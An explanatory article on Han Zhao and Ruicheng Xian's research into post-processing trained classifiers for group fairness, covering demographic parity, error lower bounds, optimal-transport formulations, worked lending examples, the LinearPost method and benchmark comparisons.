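# Han Zhao's work on fair classification via post-processing

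## What does it mean to make a trained classifier fair, and why can it cost accuracy?

In machine learning, fair classification is the study of how a model that sorts people into classes, such as loan applicants into "approve" and "deny", can treat demographic groups alike. Its methods usually reduce the model's accuracy somewhat. In a series of papers, Han Zhao, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, and Zhao's former doctoral student Ruicheng Xian examine how much of that reduction is unavoidable and how much comes from a poor method.

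Zhao finished a PhD at Carnegie Mellon University in 2020 and joined Illinois in 2021, according to the Siebel School of Computing and Data Science's profile page *Han Zhao*. In *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, Zhao and Gordon (2019) proved a lower bound on the errors of fair classifiers. Zhao then studied the same question for regression, where a model predicts a number instead of a class. In 2023, Xian, Lang Yin and Zhao presented an exact answer for classification at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). In a follow-up, *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification*, Xian and Zhao (2024) extended the correction method to more fairness criteria and named it LinearPost. A second 2024 follow-up corrects regression models while protecting the privacy of the people in the data. Xian's dissertation, *A post-processing framework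 for group fairness* (2025), brings together much of this work. The US National Science Foundation is funding further work in the same direction with $600,000 through July 2030, as Adams (2025) reported in *CS professor Han Zhao wins two NSF awards*.

### Scores, decisions and parity

A classifier of this kind works in two steps. First, a score function uses the available facts about a person to estimate the probability of each class, such as an 80% chance that an applicant will repay. The second step turns those probabilities into a decision, normally by picking the most likely class. A score function that outputs the true probabilities is Bayes-optimal, meaning that no other use of the same facts could do better. Its predictions will still sometimes be wrong, because one in five applicants with a true score of 80% will default and the facts don't show which ones. Labels are called noisy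 when the facts don't fully determine the outcome, as in this example, and noiseless when they do.

A classifier may also be randomized, meaning that it chooses the class for each input at random, with fixed probabilities. Suppose a bank wants to approve 60% of a group whose members all have the same score. Without a lottery, it can only approve all of them or none. Agarwal and Deshpande (2022) studied when such randomization improves accuracy under a fairness constraint.

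Demographic parity is the criterion at the center of Zhao's work. It requires every group to receive each output at the same rate, up to a tolerance α:

| P(h(X) = y | A = a) − P(h(X) = y | A = a′) | ≤ α, for every class y and every pair of groups a and a′.

Here h is the classifier, X the person's features and A the person's group. The rates must match exactly if α = 0, while with α = 0.05 a bank may approve 60% of one group and 55% of another. This condition has many names, including statistical parity, equal acceptance rate and benchmarking. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) proves that "demographic population representativity", a measure from applied work, is equivalent to it.

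An attribute-aware classifier has access to the person's group when it decides, and an attribute-blind one does not. Blindness does not produce parity, because other features, taken together, often reveal the group. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) call this problem "redundant encodings" in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. Blindness also makes correction harder, because a method that balances group rates must then estimate each person's group. Sometimes blindness is unavoidable because, as Xian notes, the law can restrict direct access to sensitive attributes.

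### A lending example

Suppose a bank has 200 loan applicants, 100 from each of two groups, and unrealistically knows exactly who would repay. Those who would repay number 75 in group 1 and 50 in group 2. The table compares three policies.

| Policy | Approved, group 1 | Approved, group 2 | Share of repayers approved (group 1 / group 2) | Share of defaulters approved (group 1 / group 2) | Wrong decisions |
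|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve exactly the repayers | 75 | 50 | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% | 0 of 200 |
| Approve 75 in each group | 75 | 75 | 100% / 100% | 0% / 50% | 25 of 200 |
| Approve 50 in each group | 50 | 50 | 67% / 100% | 0% / 0% | 25 of 200 |

Approving exactly the repayers violates parity by 25 percentage points but satisfies equalized odds, which Hardt and colleagues proposed as an alternative. Equalized odds compares groups only among people with the same true label. Repayers must have the same chance of a loan in both groups, and so must defaulters. A weaker version, equal opportunity, applies this requirement only to repayers. Approving 75 applicants in each group satisfies both parity and equal opportunity but fails equalized odds, because half of group 2's defaulters get a loan and none of group 1's do.

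A bank cannot in general satisfy both parity and equalized odds. Suppose equalized odds holds, so that in both groups a share *t* of repayers and a share *f* of defaulters get loans. Group 1's approval rate is then 0.75*t* + 0.25*f* and group 2's is 0.5*t* + 0.5*f*. These differ by 0.25(*t* − *f*), which is zero only if *t* = *f*, meaning that repayers are no more likely than defaulters to get loans. The conflict disappears if both groups repay equally often. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (Zhao, Coston and colleagues, 2019) shows that a classifier satisfying equalized odds still never has a larger parity gap than the perfect classifier.

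### The dispute over demographic parity

Hardt and colleagues call parity "seriously flawed", and the table shows one of their reasons. A bank that knew every outcome in advance and lent to exactly the people who would repay would break the rule, although it is hard to see whom it would wrong. They also object that parity requires equal approval rates but doesn't restrict which applicants a bank approves in each group. A lender could choose carefully in group 1 and approve applicants in group 2 at random, as long as the rates matched. This can happen unintentionally when a model has little training data on one group.

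It can also happen on purpose. In *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011), Cynthia Dwork and colleagues describe an organization that selects unqualified members of a group to build a case against selecting from that group later. They also show that parity for a whole group does not guarantee parity for its subsets. The survey *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) considers parity particularly easy to game.

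The argument from the perfect predictor, however, assumes that the label can be trusted. If the label is a supervisor's rating or an arrest, a model that predicts it perfectly will also reproduce whatever prejudice went into it. The same survey recommends parity where flawed or biased measurement makes the label untrustworthy, and where regulation imposes a standard. *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* (Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, 2020) examines a moral version of this idea, that parity should hold if and only if the groups' predictive features differ because of unjust social disparities or measurement errors. Under that view, whether the bank should enforce parity would depend on why group 2 repays less often. Neither the table nor a much larger one could settle that question. Hardt and colleagues proved that tests using only predictions, outcomes and group membership cannot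 always distinguish situations that intuitively call for different verdicts.

The dispute affects how to interpret the results on accuracy. The accuracy lost to parity is the increase in the lowest possible error rate when a classifier must meet the criterion, where "error" means disagreement with the recorded label. If the records are biased, some of that increase is disagreement with wrong labels, which may not be a real loss.

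### Where to correct a model

A developer who has chosen a fairness criterion can enforce it at several stages. Pre-processing cleans or reweights the training data, but Xian and Zhao note that a model trained on the altered data may still be unfair. In-processing builds the criterion into training. One common method trains a neural network alongside an adversary, a second network trained to predict each person's group from the first network's internal representation. If the adversary can't predict the group, decisions based on that representation can't depend much on it. In-processing requires specialized optimization, and changing the criterion means retraining the model.

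Post-processing changes only how a trained model's scores are turned into decisions. In its simplest form, the bank sets a separate cutoff for each group, for instance a score of 0.6 in group 1 and 0.5 in group 2. Hardt and colleagues achieved equalized odds this way, using randomized cutoffs where necessary. The method takes little computation, and it works for a company that rents a large model and cannot retrain it.

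The best fair classifier can be computed from Bayes-optimal scores, so with such scores post-processing does no worse than in-processing, which builds fairness in during training. For weaker models, Xian and Zhao cite evidence on both sides. Woodworth and colleagues constructed cases in 2017 where post-processing does worse than in-processing, while Cruz and Hardt found in 2024 that on real data post-processing tended to give the better trade-off between accuracy and fairness.

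### Moving distributions at the lowest cost

To reach parity, a post-processing method has to change some people's outputs until the groups' distributions of outputs match. Optimal transport is the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another with the least total movement, where each portion moved counts as its size times the distance it travels.

Suppose half of one group has a score of 0.2 and half 0.6, while in another group half has 0.4 and half 0.8. Moving 0.2 to 0.4 and 0.6 to 0.8 shifts everyone by 0.2, for a total cost of 0.2. The alternative is to move 0.2 up to 0.8 and 0.6 down to 0.4, which costs half of 0.6 plus half of 0.2, or 0.4. The cheaper plan wins, and its cost, 0.2, is the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions. (A common variant squares the distances travelled and takes a root at the end.)

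A Wasserstein barycenter of several distributions is a distribution that makes the weighted total distance of moving them all onto it as small as possible. With equal weights, one barycenter in this example puts half the people at 0.3 and half at 0.7. Each group moves by 0.1, so the weighted total is 0.1. Another barycenter is the first group's own distribution. Only the second group then moves, by 0.2, and half of that is also 0.1.

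The lending example fits this scheme if the only two points are "deny" and "approve" and each changed decision counts as 1. The perfect decisions split 25/75 in group 1 and 50/50 in group 2, so the distance between the two distributions is 0.25. Moving both onto a barycenter produces an error rate of half that, 0.125, or 25 wrong decisions out of 200. Both parity policies in the table have exactly this error rate, although one lends to people who will default and the other turns away people who would have repaid.

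### Zhao and Gordon's lower bound

Zhao and Gordon proved that no cleverer policy exists. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the base rates, the shares of each group whose true label is positive. Any classifier that satisfies exact parity then has

error in group 1 + error in group 2 ≥ |*p*₁ − *p*₂|.

Parity means that the classifier approves the same share *r* of both groups. If 75% of a group would repay and the bank approves 60%, it must be wrong about at least 15% of the group, whichever applicants it approves. In general, the error rate in a group is at least the distance between its base rate and *r*. The distances for the two groups add up to at least |*p*₁ − *p*₂| by the triangle inequality, so the two error rates do too, which proves the bound. The proof assumes nothing about features, training methods or model size, so the bound applies to every classifier, attribute-aware or attribute-blind.

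With base rates of 75% and 50%, the two groups' error rates must sum to at least 25 points, so at least one group has an error rate of 12.5% or more. If the groups are the same size, the overall error is also at least 12.5%, even though the labels are perfectly predictable. Each point by which the approval rates may differ lowers the minimum sum by one point, so a 10-point tolerance lowers it to 15 points and the minimum overall error to 7.5%.

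If group 1 makes up 80% of applicants, the bank makes the fewest errors by approving 75% of each group. Its overall error rate is then only 5%, but all the errors fall on group 2, where a quarter of the decisions are wrong. Zhao and Gordon point out this possibility, which is why their bound adds the groups' error rates without weighting them by group size.

In the journal version, Zhao and Gordon (2022) showed that a randomized classifier can attain the bound, given access to the Bayes-optimal classifiers. They also found that with more than two groups, the smallest possible sum no longer has a closed formula, but it can be computed efficiently by solving a linear program, a standard type of optimization problem. They called this the TV-barycenter problem, after total variation, the distance used to count changed decisions in the lending example.

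The bound can be uninformative when labels are noisy, as in an experiment by Zhao and Gordon. They trained a network on 1994 US census records to predict who earned at least $50,000 a year, which was true of 31.0% of the men and 11.3% of the women. Parity therefore requires the two groups' error rates to sum to at least 19.7 points. But the network's error rates already summed to 27.5 points without any fairness constraint, well above this bound. Adversarial training reduced the gap between men's and women's positive prediction rates from 18.9 points to 3.2 and raised overall error only from 15.7% to 16.6%. A much stronger adversarial penalty reduced the gap only slightly further, to 2.8 points, and raised the error to 20.1%.

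The paper treats the rising error as confirmation of its theory, and the error does move in the predicted direction. But the last step seems to add more error than necessary. Anyone who knew each person's sex could have closed those 0.4 points by changing 0.4% of the decisions in one group, which adds at most 0.4 points to that group's error. The bound can't be used to detect this excess, because it depends only on the base rates. When labels are noisy, changing some decisions adds much less error than changing others. Denying an applicant with a 55% chance of repaying raises the chance of a mistake from 45% to 55%, while denying someone certain to repay raises it from 0% to 100%. The error that parity actually adds therefore depends on how many borderline people each group has.

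By 2022, researchers had worked out the best fair classifier for parts of this problem. Denis and colleagues allowed several classes but only two groups, while Gaucher and colleagues and Zeng and colleagues dealt with two classes. Zhao and Gordon's formula gave the exact minimum error only for noiseless labels. Nobody had yet found the minimum error in the general case, with noisy labels and any number of groups and classes.

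## What is the lowest error possible under demographic parity?

In *Fair and Optimal Classification via Post-Processing*, Xian, Yin and Zhao (2022) found a formula for the minimum error in this general case. The formula applies to attribute-aware classifiers, which may be randomized.

### From error to distance

The derivation starts by writing scores and decisions as pairs of numbers. An applicant with a 90% chance of repaying has the score (0.1, 0.9), where the first number is the probability of default. A denial is (1, 0) and an approval is (0, 1). The ℓ1 distance between two pairs is the sum of the absolute differences between their entries, and half the distance from a score to a decision is the probability that the decision is a mistake. For this applicant, the distance to approval is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 and the distance to denial is 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8, so the probability of a mistake is 0.1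 for approval and 0.9 for denial.

This works for any number of classes. If *s* is a person's true class probabilities and *e*ᵢ is the list with a 1 for class *i* and zeros elsewhere, then ‖*s* − *e*ᵢ‖₁ = 2(1 − *s*ᵢ), which is twice the chance that class *i* is wrong. Averaging over the population gives

err(h) = ½ E‖f\*(X) − h(X)‖₁,

where f\* is the Bayes-optimal score function and h is the classifier. The proof relies on the fact that f\* captures everything the features reveal about the label, so knowing the classifier's decision adds nothing further.

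Suppose the share of people who receive each class is fixed, say at 60% approvals and 40% denials. Any classifier with those rates moves people from their scores to the two decisions, and its error is half the total distance. Conversely, any transport plan defines a classifier. If the plan sends 30% of the people at some score to "approve", the classifier approves each person with that score with probability 0.3. Minimizing error at fixed output rates is therefore an optimal transport problem. The minimum error is ½W₁(*r*, *q*), half the Wasserstein distance between the distribution of true scores *r* and the output rates *q*.

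Demographic parity only constrains the output rates. An attribute-aware classifier can use a different rule in each group, so once the rates are fixed, each group has its own separate transport problem. It remains to choose the best rates:

minimum error = min Σₐ (*w*ₐ/2) W₁(*r*ₐ, *q*ₐ), subject to |*q*ₐ(y) − *q*ₐ′(y)| ≤ α for every class y and every pair of groups a and a′.

Here *w*ₐ is group a's share of the population. When α = 0, all groups have the same *q*, and the problem is to find a Wasserstein barycenter supported only on the classes. The problem is convex, so standard methods can solve it. When labels are noiseless, every score is at a class, and the formula reduces to the one Zhao and Gordon studied.

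With noisy labels, the transport cost is positive even without a fairness criterion, because a score of 0.9 has to move to 0 or 1. Only the increase above that baseline is due to the parity constraint.

### A worked example

Suppose a bank has two equally large groups of applicants. In group A, half have a 90% chance of repaying and half have a 60% chance. In group B, half have an 80% chance and half have a 20% chance. The bank knows these probabilities but not who will repay.

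| Policy | Approved, A | Approved, B | Error, A | Error, B | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best without a constraint | 100% | 50% | 25% | 20% | 22.5% |
| Best with α = 0.2 | 70% | 50% | 31% | 20% | 25.5% |
| Best with exact parity | 50% | 50% | 35% | 20% | 27.5% |
| Approve everyone | 100% | 100% | 25% | 50% | 37.5% |

Without a constraint, the bank approves everyone who is more likely than not to repay. To reach parity, it can deny A's 0.6 scorers or approve B's 0.2 scorers. Denying someone with a score of 0.6 raises the chance of a mistake from 40% to 60%. These people are a quarter of all applicants, so the overall error rises by a quarter of 20 points, or 5 points. Approving someone with a score of 0.2 raises the chance of a mistake from 20% to 80%, which adds 15 points overall. Denying A's 0.6 scorers therefore adds less error, and the bank then approves half of each group.

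The groups' base rates are 75% and 50%, the same as in the earlier lending example with noiseless labels. Parity raises the error by only 5 points here, compared with 12.5 in that example, although the total error here is much higher. The difference comes from A's 0.6 scorers, who are borderline cases.

### The best fair classifier

The same derivation produces the classifier, which computes the Bayes-optimal score and then applies the optimal transport plan for the person's group. If the scores are spread continuously, with no cluster of people at exactly the same score, the plan adds a fixed offset to each class's probability and picks the class with the highest total. The offsets differ between groups. Suppose a person has probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for three classes, and the person's group has an offset of 0.25 for the second class and none for the others. The totals are 0.5, 0.55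 and 0.2, so the classifier picks the second class.

Earlier theorems about plans of this form did not cover the ℓ1 distance, so Xian and colleagues proved that such a plan exists and is unique for that distance. In *Fairness guarantee in multi-class classification*, Denis, Elie and colleagues (2021) had already derived the same form for two groups with a different method, Lagrange multipliers.

With two classes, the offsets give each group its own approval threshold. In the worked example, thresholds of 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B produce exact parity. With two groups, Denis and colleagues' formula moves one threshold up from 0.5 and the other down, each by an amount inversely proportional to the group's size. If A had four times as many members as B, B's threshold would move four times as far as A's.

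The bank can apply such a rule only if it knows each applicant's group. Globus-Harris, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Multicalibrated Regression for Downstream Fairness*, note that US consumer lenders may not directly consider membership in protected groups such as race, although they may use demographic information to design and audit their decision process. So the bank in the example could not use these thresholds for racial groups in the United States. The lowest error possible for an attribute-blind classifier, which doesn't use the group, may be higher than the formula's minimum. It can't be lower, because an attribute-aware classifier could also ignore the group.

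### Why the best classifier may need a lottery

With a tolerance of 0.2, the bank should approve 70% of group A. The 0.9 scorers make up 50%, so the other 20% must come from the 0.6 scorers, of whom the bank approves 40%. It can do no better than choose them at random, because the score already includes all the information about repayment in the bank's data. With thresholds alone, the bank could approve only none, half or all of each group. Its best option within the tolerance would then be to approve half of each group, with an error of 27.5%, which is 2 percentage points higher than with random selection. Agarwal and Deshpande give a starker example in *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation*, where the only deterministic classifiers that satisfy parity give everyone the same decision and are wrong half the time, while a randomized classifier that satisfies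 parity has an error rate of 3/8.

Randomization can give two applicants with identical files different decisions, which Xian and Zhao acknowledge people could perceive as unfair. They suggest accepting approximate parity by turning the randomization off and adjusting the tolerance. For example, Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, show a case under equalized odds where a tolerance of 0.05 makes randomization unnecessary.

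In the worked example, however, the bank can reach exact parity without a lottery and needs one only to take advantage of the tolerance. If it refuses to draw lots, it must either accept the 27.5% error or let approval rates differ by 50 points. The suggestion works best when few people share the same score, because a threshold can then produce almost any approval rate. The bank could also break ties by an irrelevant detail, such as the application number, which would be deterministic and equally accurate but almost as arbitrary as a lottery.

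Thresholds that differ by group raise a related problem even without a lottery. If the threshold is 0.7 for group A and 0.3 for group B, an applicant with a score of 0.5 gets a loan only in group B. This conflicts with individual fairness, the principle of "treating similar individuals similarly". *Equalised Odds is not Equal Individual Odds* (2023) considers this principle alongside equalized odds for threshold-based post-processing methods.

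### When parity is free and when it is not

When labels are noiseless, demographic parity doesn't raise the lowest possible error if and only if the groups have the same base rate. Xian and colleagues give two small examples where this rule fails because the labels are noisy.

In one example, everyone in the first group belongs to the positive class, and each member of the second has a 50% chance of belonging to it. In lending terms, the first group always repays and the second repays half the time. If the groups are equally large, approving everyone gives an error of 25%, and no classifier can do better, with or without parity. Parity therefore doesn't increase the error, even though the base rates are 100% and 50%. Approving or rejecting someone in the second group is equally likely to be wrong, so the bank can approve the whole group to achieve parity.

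In the other example, a third of each group would repay. The bank can identify the repayers in the first group perfectly, but every applicant in the second has the same score of one third. Without a constraint, it approves the repayers in the first group and nobody in the second. The errors are 0% and 33.3%, or 16.7% overall if the groups are equally large. Under exact parity, the best policy is to approve a third of each group, choosing by lottery in the second. This raises the second group's error to 44.4% and the overall error by about 5.6 points to 22.2%, even though the groups repay equally often.

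The added error arises because the bank knows less about the second group than the first. The best policy under parity looks much like the one Hardt and colleagues warned about, with careful selection in one group and random selection in the other, even without bad intent or a badly trained model. In this example, better data on the second group would reduce the added error, and if the bank could identify the repayers in both groups, there would be none. More generally, parity adds no error whenever the true scores have the same distribution in every group.

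### Scores that are not Bayes-optimal

In practice nobody has the true probabilities. If the bank applies the same procedure to an imperfect score function f, the result still satisfies parity, because the transport plan fixes each group's output rates whatever the scores mean. (This assumes that the bank knows how the scores are distributed in each group, which it has to estimate from data.) Only the accuracy suffers, and Xian and colleagues proved a limit on how much:

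error of the resulting classifier − minimum error ≤ E‖f(X, A) − f\*(X, A)‖₁.

Half of this allowance covers the mistakes from moving people according to wrong scores, and the other half covers choosing the wrong output rates.

With two classes, the ℓ1 distance is twice the difference in the probability of repayment. Scores that are off by 0.05 on average can therefore add at most 10 points of error. The actual increase can be much smaller. For example, if the bank's model gave B's 0.8 scorers a score of 0.7 and got everyone else right, the bound would allow 5 extra points of error, but the bank would still approve the same people under exact parity, with no extra error.

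A stronger guarantee applies if the scores are calibrated within each group, so that, for example, 70% of the people in group A with a score of 0.7 repay. The resulting classifier is then the best among all fair classifiers that use only the score and the group. This is because, when the score is the only feature, a calibrated score gives the true probabilities, so it is Bayes-optimal and the earlier result applies. A developer with labeled data can recalibrate scores that are not calibrated.

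A calibrated score can still be uninformative. Suppose a crude model gives everyone in group A a score of 0.75 and everyone in group B a score of 0.5. These are the base rates, so the model is calibrated. Under parity, the bank's best policy with these scores is to approve everyone, which gives an error of 37.5%. With the true probabilities, it could reach 27.5%. The error from the crude scores would also be 37.5% without the parity constraint, so a poor model can make parity appear to add no error.

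### Can training with a fairness constraint do better?

The strongest challenge to post-processing is that a model trained without regard to fairness may discard information that a fair decision needs. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues constructed examples of this for equalized odds in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (2017). In one, a person's group matches the label 90% of the time and a second feature matches it 80% of the time, independently of the group once the label is known. The most accurate classifier uses only the group. Correcting its decisions afterwards cannot fix this, because any rule that depends only on the group must ignore the group to satisfy equalized odds, and is then wrong half the time. A classifier that used only the second feature would satisfy equalized odds with an error of 20%.

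This version depends on correcting a classifier's yes-or-no decisions. Woodworth and colleagues accept that Bayes-optimal scores would avoid the problem because they would reflect both features. Globus-Harris and colleagues take the example as a reason to post-process scores instead of decisions. But Woodworth and colleagues also show that scores can fail if the developer restricts the type of model. A linear model limited to one feature again uses the group, so its scores contain no other information. Woodworth and colleagues conclude that fairness has to be part of training.

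A similar example exists for demographic parity. Suppose half of each of two equally large groups has a good credit history. In group 1, people with a good history always repay and the others repay 80% of the time. In group 2, people with a good history repay 40% of the time and the others never do. A model limited to one feature will use group membership, which predicts repayment better than credit history because the groups' average repayment rates are 90% and 20%. Its scores are calibrated, but the best fair policy based on them is to approve everyone, with an error of 45%. If the developer imposed parity during training, the model would instead use credit history and approve everyone with a good history, with an error of 35%.

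Globus-Harris and colleagues rule out such failures by requiring the scores to be multicalibrated, which means correct on average both within each group and among the people whom each model in the permitted class would approve. The scores in the credit example fail this test because people in group 1 with a good history have a score of 0.9, but all of them repay. If the multicalibration error is ε, post-processing has an error at most 5ε + 4√ε above that of the best fair model in the class. Even ε = 0.0001 therefore allows about 4 extra percentage points of error. Their main theorem concerns false positive rates with two classes, and they extend the approach to demographic parity in an appendix.

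This answers the objection only if the developer can use a richer score. In the credit example, a multicalibrated score has to use both the group and the credit history, so a one-feature model cannot produce it. If the developer uses one feature only to make training easier, they can drop that restriction for the score. If a regulator or customer insists on a one-feature model, training with the fairness constraint still has an advantage.

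Cruz and Hardt tested whether such failures occur in practice. They trained 11,000 models on six datasets, with and without fairness methods. Earlier comparisons had often been unfair to post-processing, either because they required exact equality from it while allowing other methods some tolerance, or because the methods started from models of different quality. To remove the second problem, Cruz and Hardt took each fairness-trained model and reset its group thresholds for accuracy alone, which revealed how good its underlying scores were. They then post-processed the single most accurate model to each level of tolerance, and the results matched or beat every other model they tested, within statistical error.

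This is strong evidence that Woodworth and colleagues' examples are unusual in practice, but it doesn't show that fairness methods are useless during training. On three of the five census tasks, models trained with a fairness method produced the most accurate scores. The tests also covered only equalized odds and only tabular data, on which common methods probably come close to Bayes-optimal scores. Cruz and Hardt left images and text to future work.

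## How do the algorithms work on real data, and how well?

The formula for the minimum error assumes that the bank knows the exact distribution of scores in each group. A real bank has only a sample of applicants, and many new applicants will have scores that do not appear in that sample. Xian and colleagues turned the formula into an algorithm that works from a sample.

### From a sample to a decision rule

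The bank trains its score function as usual and then takes a second sample of applicants who played no part in the training. It needs only their scores and groups, so it doesn't have to wait to see who repays. The algorithm decides what share of the people at each score should receive each class. If γₐ(*s*, *i*) is the share of group a that has the score *s* and receives class *i*, the algorithm minimizes

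Σₐ Σₛ Σᵢ (*w*ₐ/2) ‖*s* − *e*ᵢ‖₁ γₐ(*s*, *i*),

which is the error rate on the sample if the scores are right. Everyone must receive a class, and the groups' rates must stay within the tolerance. This is a linear program, and its solution contains both the best output rates and the transport plan for each group.

The plan covers only the scores in the sample. If it approves applicants at 0.71 and denies those at 0.68, it doesn't cover a new applicant at 0.70. The algorithm therefore extracts a set of class offsets that reproduces the plan and applies to new scores. With two classes, any threshold between 0.68 and 0.71 works. With three, the possible scores fill a triangle with one class at each corner, and the borders between the classes form a Y. The algorithm finds a center for the Y that puts every sampled person in the region for the class the plan assigned. Usually many centers work,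 and Xian and colleagues pick one that leaves wide margins around the borders. In preliminary tests, this gave lower error and smaller disparities than an arbitrary choice.

Offsets can't split a cluster of people who share a score. In the earlier example with a tolerance of 0.2, the bank had to approve 40% of group A's 0.6 scorers. Adding a little random noise to every score solves this problem. The 0.6 scorers then have slightly different scores around 0.6, and a threshold within that range can approve 40% of them.

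### Why the smallest group limits precision

Because the bank sets its rule on a sample, the approval rates among future applicants will differ somewhat from those it planned. Xian and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the disparity exceeds α by at most an amount of order

√(*k* / (*n* · *w*ₐ)),

where *k* is the number of classes, *n* the sample size and *w*ₐ the share of the smallest group. (This leaves out constants, logarithms and a smaller term.) The product *n* · *w*ₐ is simply the number of sampled people in that group. Suppose a bank samples 10,000 applicants and 1% of them belong to a minority. With two classes, the expression is 0.14 for the minority's 100 applicants and 0.014 for the other 9,900. More data on the majority would not help. To halve the minority's figure, the bank would need four times as many minority applicants.

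### The 2023 tests

Xian and colleagues tested the algorithm on four datasets, one of them in two versions. Adult and ACSIncome contain US census data on the incomes of 48,842 and about 1.66 million people, respectively. Communities & Crime covers 1,994 US communities, which they grouped by the presence of racial minorities. BiasBios contains 393,423 online biographies, and the task is to predict which of 28 occupations each person has. The score functions were logistic regressions. For BiasBios, their inputs were numerical summaries of the text from the language model BERT.

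Zhao and his coauthors compared their method with FairProjection, the only other post-processing method they knew of for many groups and classes, which Alghamdi and colleagues published in 2022. FairProjection changes the scores as little as possible to make them fair, but it measures the change by a statistical divergence between the old and new scores, not by the number of wrong decisions.

| Task | Groups | Classes | Examples used for correction | 2023 algorithm (one CPU core) | FairProjection (GPU) |
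|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 2 | 2 | 17,095 | 0.43 s | 15 s |
| ACSIncome, two income classes | 2 | 2 | 116,515 | 2.56 s | 33 s |
| ACSIncome, five income classes | 5 | 5 | 116,515 | 109 s | 38 s |
| Communities & Crime | 4 | 5 | 698 | 0.38 s | 13 s |
| BiasBios | 2 | 28 | 137,698 | 797 s | 99 s |

The 2023 algorithm reached smaller disparities than FairProjection and lost less accuracy. Its advantage was clearest on tasks with several classes, such as BiasBios. When data was plentiful, the disparity on new examples was almost exactly the chosen α.

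The gap did not reach zero everywhere, even with α = 0. It was largest on tasks with many groups and classes, and the authors mainly suspect a shortage of data. The bound makes this plausible for Communities & Crime. Even if its four groups were equally large, each would have about 175 examples, and √(5/175) is about 0.17. Clusters of identical scores may also have contributed.

The running times depend on the size of the linear program, which has roughly one unknown for each pair of example and class, or about 3.9 million for BiasBios. Thirteen minutes is tolerable for a step that runs once, but Xian and colleagues are concerned about scalability and suggest trying faster methods such as gradient descent.

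### LinearPost

The 2023 algorithm handles only demographic parity, and it must know each person's group. Xian and Zhao's LinearPost removes both restrictions. For a person with features x, it chooses the class y with the smallest value of

r(x, y) + Σₖ g(x, k) · w(y, k).

Here r(x, y) is the estimated probability that class y is wrong, and g(x, k) is the estimated probability that the person belongs to group k. The weight w(y, k) makes class y less likely to be assigned to groups that would otherwise receive it too often, and more likely to be assigned to groups that would receive it too rarely.

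Suppose the weights for group 1 are 0.2 for approval and −0.2 for denial, and those for group 2 are the reverse. For a known member of group 1 with a probability *p* of repaying, the loss is (1 − *p*) + 0.2 for approval and *p* − 0.2 for denial. Approval has the lower loss if *p* is above 0.7. For a member of group 2, the threshold is 0.3. If the bank doesn't know the person's group but puts the chance of group 1 at 70%, the threshold is the weighted average, 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. An attribute-blind classifier's threshold therefore depends on how likely the person is to belong to each group, given the rest of their file, and can differ between members of the same group.

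The weights come from the dual of a linear program, a companion problem with one variable for each constraint. Each variable equals the rate at which the minimum error would fall if the bank loosened that constraint slightly. LinearPost divides each variable by the group's share of the population to get the weight, so small groups receive large adjustments. If the unconstrained classifier is already fair enough, the variables are zero and the formula picks the most likely class.

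LinearPost handles other criteria by changing what counts as a group. For equal opportunity, "group 1 and repays" becomes one group and "group 2 and repays" another. Equalized odds adds the two groups of defaulters. The bank can't observe who will repay, so g(x, k) is now a joint probability. If an applicant has a 70% chance of being in group 1, and an 80% chance of repaying given that they are in group 1, they have a 56% chance of being in "group 1 and repays".

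This approach can't express predictive parity, which requires approved applicants to repay at the same rate in every group. That criterion compares people who received the same decision, so the groups being compared depend on the classifier. *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* (2025) describes a post-processing method that covers predictive parity and can also limit gaps in approval rates and in true and false positive rates. In tests on COMPAS (a dataset on criminal reoffending) and ACSIncome, the method kept the chosen gaps within a set limit, such as 0.05, on the data used for the correction, or relaxed that limit as little as possible where necessary.

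### Why group predictions must be calibrated

If the bank knows everyone's group, it can enforce demographic parity even with poor scores. An attribute-blind bank has to estimate each group's approval rate from its group predictions. Suppose 100 applicants have identical predictions, including a 70% chance of being in group 1. LinearPost counts 70 of them toward group 1. It doesn't need to know which 70, but if 90 of them actually belong to group 1, the algorithm equalizes the wrong approval rates.

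Xian and Zhao proved that exact fairness requires group predictions to be correct only on average. Among people with the same predicted class probabilities and the same predicted group probabilities, the predicted share of each group must match the actual share. A group predictor can therefore be quite inaccurate about individuals and still be good enough for fairness. For equal opportunity and equalized odds, this condition matters even if the bank knows everyone's demographic group, because the groups in these criteria also depend on the unknown label.

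Errors in the group predictor can also reduce accuracy, especially at small tolerances. An example adapted to lending from Xian and Zhao's appendix shows by how much. Suppose the files show with certainty who will repay, and the repayment rates of two equally large groups are 50.5% and 49.5%. Approving exactly the repayers makes no mistakes and meets a tolerance of 1 percentage point. But the group predictor overstates the link between group and repayment, so the algorithm estimates the gap at 6 points instead of 1. To meet the tolerance, it approves only one in six repayers, and the error rate is 41.7%. If the true gap and the tolerance were both 20 points, and the predictor again overstated the gap by 5 points, the algorithm would approve four in five repayers and the error rate would be 10%.

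When accuracy drops steeply near exact fairness, the fairness criterion itself may be only part of the reason. A very small α also causes avoidable overfitting, because it forces the weights to fit noise in the sample.

### LinearPost against other methods

Xian and Zhao tested LinearPost on Adult, ACSIncome, BiasBios and COMPAS, with every method making predictions without using the person's group. They compared it with two post-processing methods, FairProjection and MBS, and two in-processing methods, adversarial training and Reductions. MBS, by Chen and colleagues (2024), uses decision rules similar to LinearPost's but finds the weights by trying out combinations on labeled data. Reductions, by Agarwal and colleagues (2018), retrains the model many times and randomizes among the results. Both MBS and Reductions work only with two classes.

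Among the post-processing methods, LinearPost had the best tradeoffs in most cases, especially with several classes. MBS could reach smaller disparities but took much longer. FairProjection ran out of memory when enforcing equalized odds with several classes.

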